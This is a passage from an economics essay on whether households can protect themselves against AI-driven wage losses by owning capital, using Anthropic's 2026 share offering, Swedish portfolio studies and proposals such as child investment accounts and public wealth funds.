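A home is easier to sell, but its price may depend on the same wages. Girishankar points out that much American wealth is in housing that relies on continued income. A family with a $400,000 house and a $240,000 mortgage in a town full of office workers has a stake of $160,000. If AI eliminates many of the town's office jobs and house prices fall by 20%, that stake drops to $80,000. Landlords had the same problem in the agricultural depression.

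Land had one advantage over a house, because an owner could sell farms and keep his home, as the Strodes did. A family with an ordinary home has to move out to turn most of its value into cash.

A family could also borrow against its house to buy AI stocks. At a mortgage rate of 6%, a $100,000 loan costs $6,000 a year in interest. If the stocks yielded 4%, they would pay $4,000, so the family would have to find the other $2,000 each year until the leap came. It would also have to borrow while it still had wages to show the lender.

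Even households that own shares may not keep them long enough. In *When Stock Crashes Matter for Long-Term Investors*, an episode of the investing podcast Rational Reminder, the researcher Patrick Adams describes American tax records in which high-income households sell shares during crashes, when their earnings also tend to fall. These households are wealthy but have little ready money relative to their incomes. Working-age households typically keep only about 25% of their liquid wealth in stocks. Holding so little may be sensible for someone who would have to sell in the next recession, though it looks too cautious for someone who fears AI.

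### Rules on private shares

American law has long restricted who can buy shares in private companies. These companies sell mainly to "accredited investors", who can qualify with an income above $200,000 a year ($300,000 for a couple) or with more than $1 million in wealth, not counting their main home.

These rules explain less than they seem to, because a private company chooses its shareholders. In a large funding round, it can sell all the shares to institutions that each invest hundreds of millions of dollars. A dentist with $2 million may be legally allowed to buy shares but find nobody willing to sell to her. Rich outsiders had much the same problem buying into cotton mills.

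Funds give ordinary savers only limited access to private companies. American mutual funds may put no more than 15% of their money into assets that are hard to sell, and most index funds buy only listed shares. Large pension funds, foundations and university endowments can invest in private companies through venture capital firms. Their members and students may benefit, but a retired teacher with a fixed pension receives no more when an investment succeeds.

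### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Faisal's *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (2026) reports that private investors valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025. Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026) gives the valuations in the next three funding rounds as $183 billion, $380 billion and $965 billion. The last round was in May 2026.

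The offer price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, 24 times its value in March 2025. Investors who bought in that month's funding round had made only about 15 times their money, mainly because the company had issued many new shares since.

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. At the closing price, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion on a "fully diluted" basis, which includes shares that staff and others can still claim. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, gives a closing value of $1.27 trillion, which matches the roughly 13.3 billion shares that already existed.

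The next table follows $1,000 invested at three different times.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Invested in March 2025 | Invested at the offer price | Invested when trading opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83.00 | $15,000 | $1,000 | – |
| 19 November, open | $111.50 | $20,200 | $1,340 | $1,000 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $17,600 | $1,170 | $870 |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | $16,100 | $1,070 | $800 |
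| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $14,800 | $990 | $730 |
| 30 November | $91.88 | $16,600 | $1,110 | $820 |
| 4 December | about $120 | $21,700 | $1,450 | $1,080 |

At the end of the first day, about 85% of the gain since March 2025 had come before the public could buy at any price. Measured to 4 December, about two-thirds of the gain had come before people could buy at the offer price, and more than nine-tenths had come by the time those who had to wait for trading to open could buy.

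A household that had to sell some Anthropic shares to pay its bills after the first day of trading could have received very different sums depending on the day. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) covers 20 November and reports that the Nasdaq index fell 10% that week, so Anthropic's fall partly reflected a wider drop in technology shares. The shares touched a low of $75.61 on 24 November, against an offer price of $83 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) gives the price on 30 November. By 4 December, the shares were about 45% above the offer price and nearly 60% above their low, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

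The early investors took a real risk. Notable Capital put about 10% of the American part of its fund into the March 2025 round, and many of its backers hesitated. Bessemer, another venture firm, warned in a 2024 memo that it could lose some or all of its money. The 15-fold gain is also a poor guide to what private AI shares earn in general, because it came from a company that became worth more than a trillion dollars, and most investors pick companies that do less well.

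### Who owned Anthropic

Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4% when trading began, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. The venture firms Menlo and Lightspeed each had about $25 billion of stock at the offer price. Employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and 1.1 billion shares and similar awards. Each of the seven founders had more than $20 billion.

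Ordinary savers owned part of Anthropic before it listed, because index funds hold Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had both invested in it. This weakens the claim that index funds miss a new industry altogether. But the two companies' paper gain of about $260 billion added at most about 8% to their combined value, since each was worth more than $1.6 trillion. An index-fund investor with $10,000 in those two companies made at most about $800 from Anthropic, while $10,000 invested directly in Anthropic in March 2025 gained $140,000.

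Anthropic's initial public offering covered 1.127 billion shares, about 8.5% of those in existence (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. That is at most about $19 billion of stock, or $140 for each American household.

The share-index company MSCI planned to add Anthropic to its large-company indexes on 1 December. Funds that track those indexes would then buy at the market price, after early investors had made most of their gains. Such indexes usually count only shares that are free to trade, so Anthropic's weight would at first be much smaller than if all its shares counted. More stock could reach the market from 15 December, when holders of up to 303 million restricted securities could become free to sell.

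New shareholders also get very little control. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders gets 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust, set up to protect the company's public mission, can choose most of the directors. This may serve the mission well, but it supports Millidge's point that owning shares in a company doesn't mean controlling what it does.

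Access alone would not have given households large enough holdings. If American households had owned all of Anthropic in equal parts, each would have had about $13,000 of stock at the end of the first day, less than 4% of the $341,000 needed in the earlier example.

### Whether workers hedge their jobs

Some of the best evidence on how workers invest comes from Sweden, where tax records once listed each household's shares. Massa and Simonov (2006), in *Hedging, Familiarity and Portfolio Choice*, found that Swedes tended to buy shares closely related to their incomes, which is the opposite of hedging. They preferred companies that were related to their work, located near them, or already in their portfolios for a long time. Massa and Simonov attribute this to better information, since these investors earned more than they would have by hedging. A nurse who buys shares in a medical company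 may know the product well, but she could lose both wages and savings if health spending falls.

Workers seem to take less investment risk when their pay is riskier. In *Hedging labor income risk*, Betermier and colleagues (2012) followed Swedish households that changed industries and found that those who moved to jobs with less stable wages reduced their holdings of risky assets. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a person can hold fewer shares overall and still choose them from her own industry. But for someone who fears losing income to AI, cutting back on shares would also remove the hedge against that loss.

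There is little evidence yet on whether people in jobs exposed to AI have changed what they own. At AI companies, being paid in shares leads workers to own more of their employer. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 current and former Anthropic employees had holdings of more than $10 million after the flotation. Stock worth $10 million at the first day's close was worth about $8.4 million three trading days later. Employees with that much can afford such a fall, but a recent recruit with most of her savings in company stock may not be able to.

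AI could also advise workers on what to buy. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, found that following GPT-5.2's advice would lead people to own more diversified share funds, take less risk as they aged and keep larger savings buffers. But *AI managed household portfolios* found that language models recommended portfolios concentrated in large technology companies whose shares had been rising. Media attention explained these choices better than skill in picking stocks did.

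An AI model may give sound general advice and still choose badly when someone asks it to pick stocks. If it listed large technology companies, a software engineer who bought their shares would add to her risk, because her wages already depend on the same industry. Neither kind of advice helps much with the main obstacle, because a household with $9,000 in shares can't protect $30,000 of wages by choosing better shares.

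### Giving households capital

The United States already has a small national scheme. Under a 2025 law, the federal government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, to be invested in funds that track broad American share indexes. Parents don't have to choose investments, so information and habit are no longer barriers. But $1,000 that earns 5% a year becomes only about $2,400 after 18 years. With the same 4% yield and 50% rise in dividends as before, it would replace $48 a year of lost wages. Cannon's proposed accounts for adults would reach people already at work and hold technology stocks, which are a stronger hedge, but these accounts would also need very large deposits.

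Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025), in *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, propose helping households to save more, especially those with little capital. They think this would help most in countries where saving is low and welfare is less generous, or where the population is ageing fast. Where households already save a lot, the paper proposes letting people withdraw part of their long-term savings early, perhaps a third, if the government declares a prolonged period of high unemployment.

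Early withdrawal would make pensions more liquid. Someone with $150,000 in her account could take out $50,000, enough to replace $30,000 a year for 20 months. That would help during a job search, but the paper cites Israeli studies in which mass layoffs reduced workers' incomes for much longer. Withdrawals would also depend on the government declaring an emergency. If AI displaced translators and bookkeepers while most people kept their jobs, the government might never declare one, and those workers could not reach their savings.

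Encouraging people to save does less to increase the size of small holdings, because households with the least capital can usually save the least from their pay. A subsidy could help them, provided the government did not also pay richer households to move existing savings into the scheme. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues recognise this risk and want the policy to favour people with few assets.

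Girishankar's "AI Homestead" is named after the nineteenth-century law that gave public land to settlers. It would give people rights to some of the value of their data, and make large computing companies provide cheap computing power to the communities around their data centres. It would also require some federally supported AI ventures to give their workers shares, which would open private companies to people who could not otherwise invest in them. Only employees of those ventures would benefit, so a bookkeeper who lost her job to AI would get no shares in the company whose software replaced her. The shares would also tie workers' savings to their employer.

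A public wealth fund could reach everyone by buying shares on behalf of citizens and either paying them a dividend or supporting the public budget. Girishankar notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for a national one in April 2026. Norway built its fund from oil income, and at the end of 2025 it held about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each resident. That is about what the worker in the example needs, but Norway took decades to accumulate it and had a lot of oil for a small population.

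A large public fund can also buy private shares before ordinary savers can invest, but it may still miss most of the growth. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic over three rounds and owned about 1% of it after the flotation. At the offer price, that stake was worth between $11 billion and $15 billion, depending on whether the total share count includes shares that staff could still claim. That was about two to three times what GIC had paid, much less than the 15-fold gain on shares bought in March 2025, because GIC first invested when Anthropic was already worth $183 billion.

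The cost depends on whom the fund pays. Giving every American household $341,000 of AI stocks would take about $46 trillion, four-fifths of the value of all the shares households now own. If one household in ten lost $30,000 a year in wages, a fund that paid only those households would need about $4.6 trillion of AI stocks, three times Anthropic's value at the offer price.

Buying that much would push up share prices and make the hedge more expensive. The government would also have to raise the money through taxes or borrowing, or require companies to hand over shares. Once it owned large stakes in AI companies, it might under-regulate them to protect its dividends. A later government could also spend the fund on something else. Chen's tax on AI owners would not require buying shares, but it might fail if the owners moved their capital abroad.
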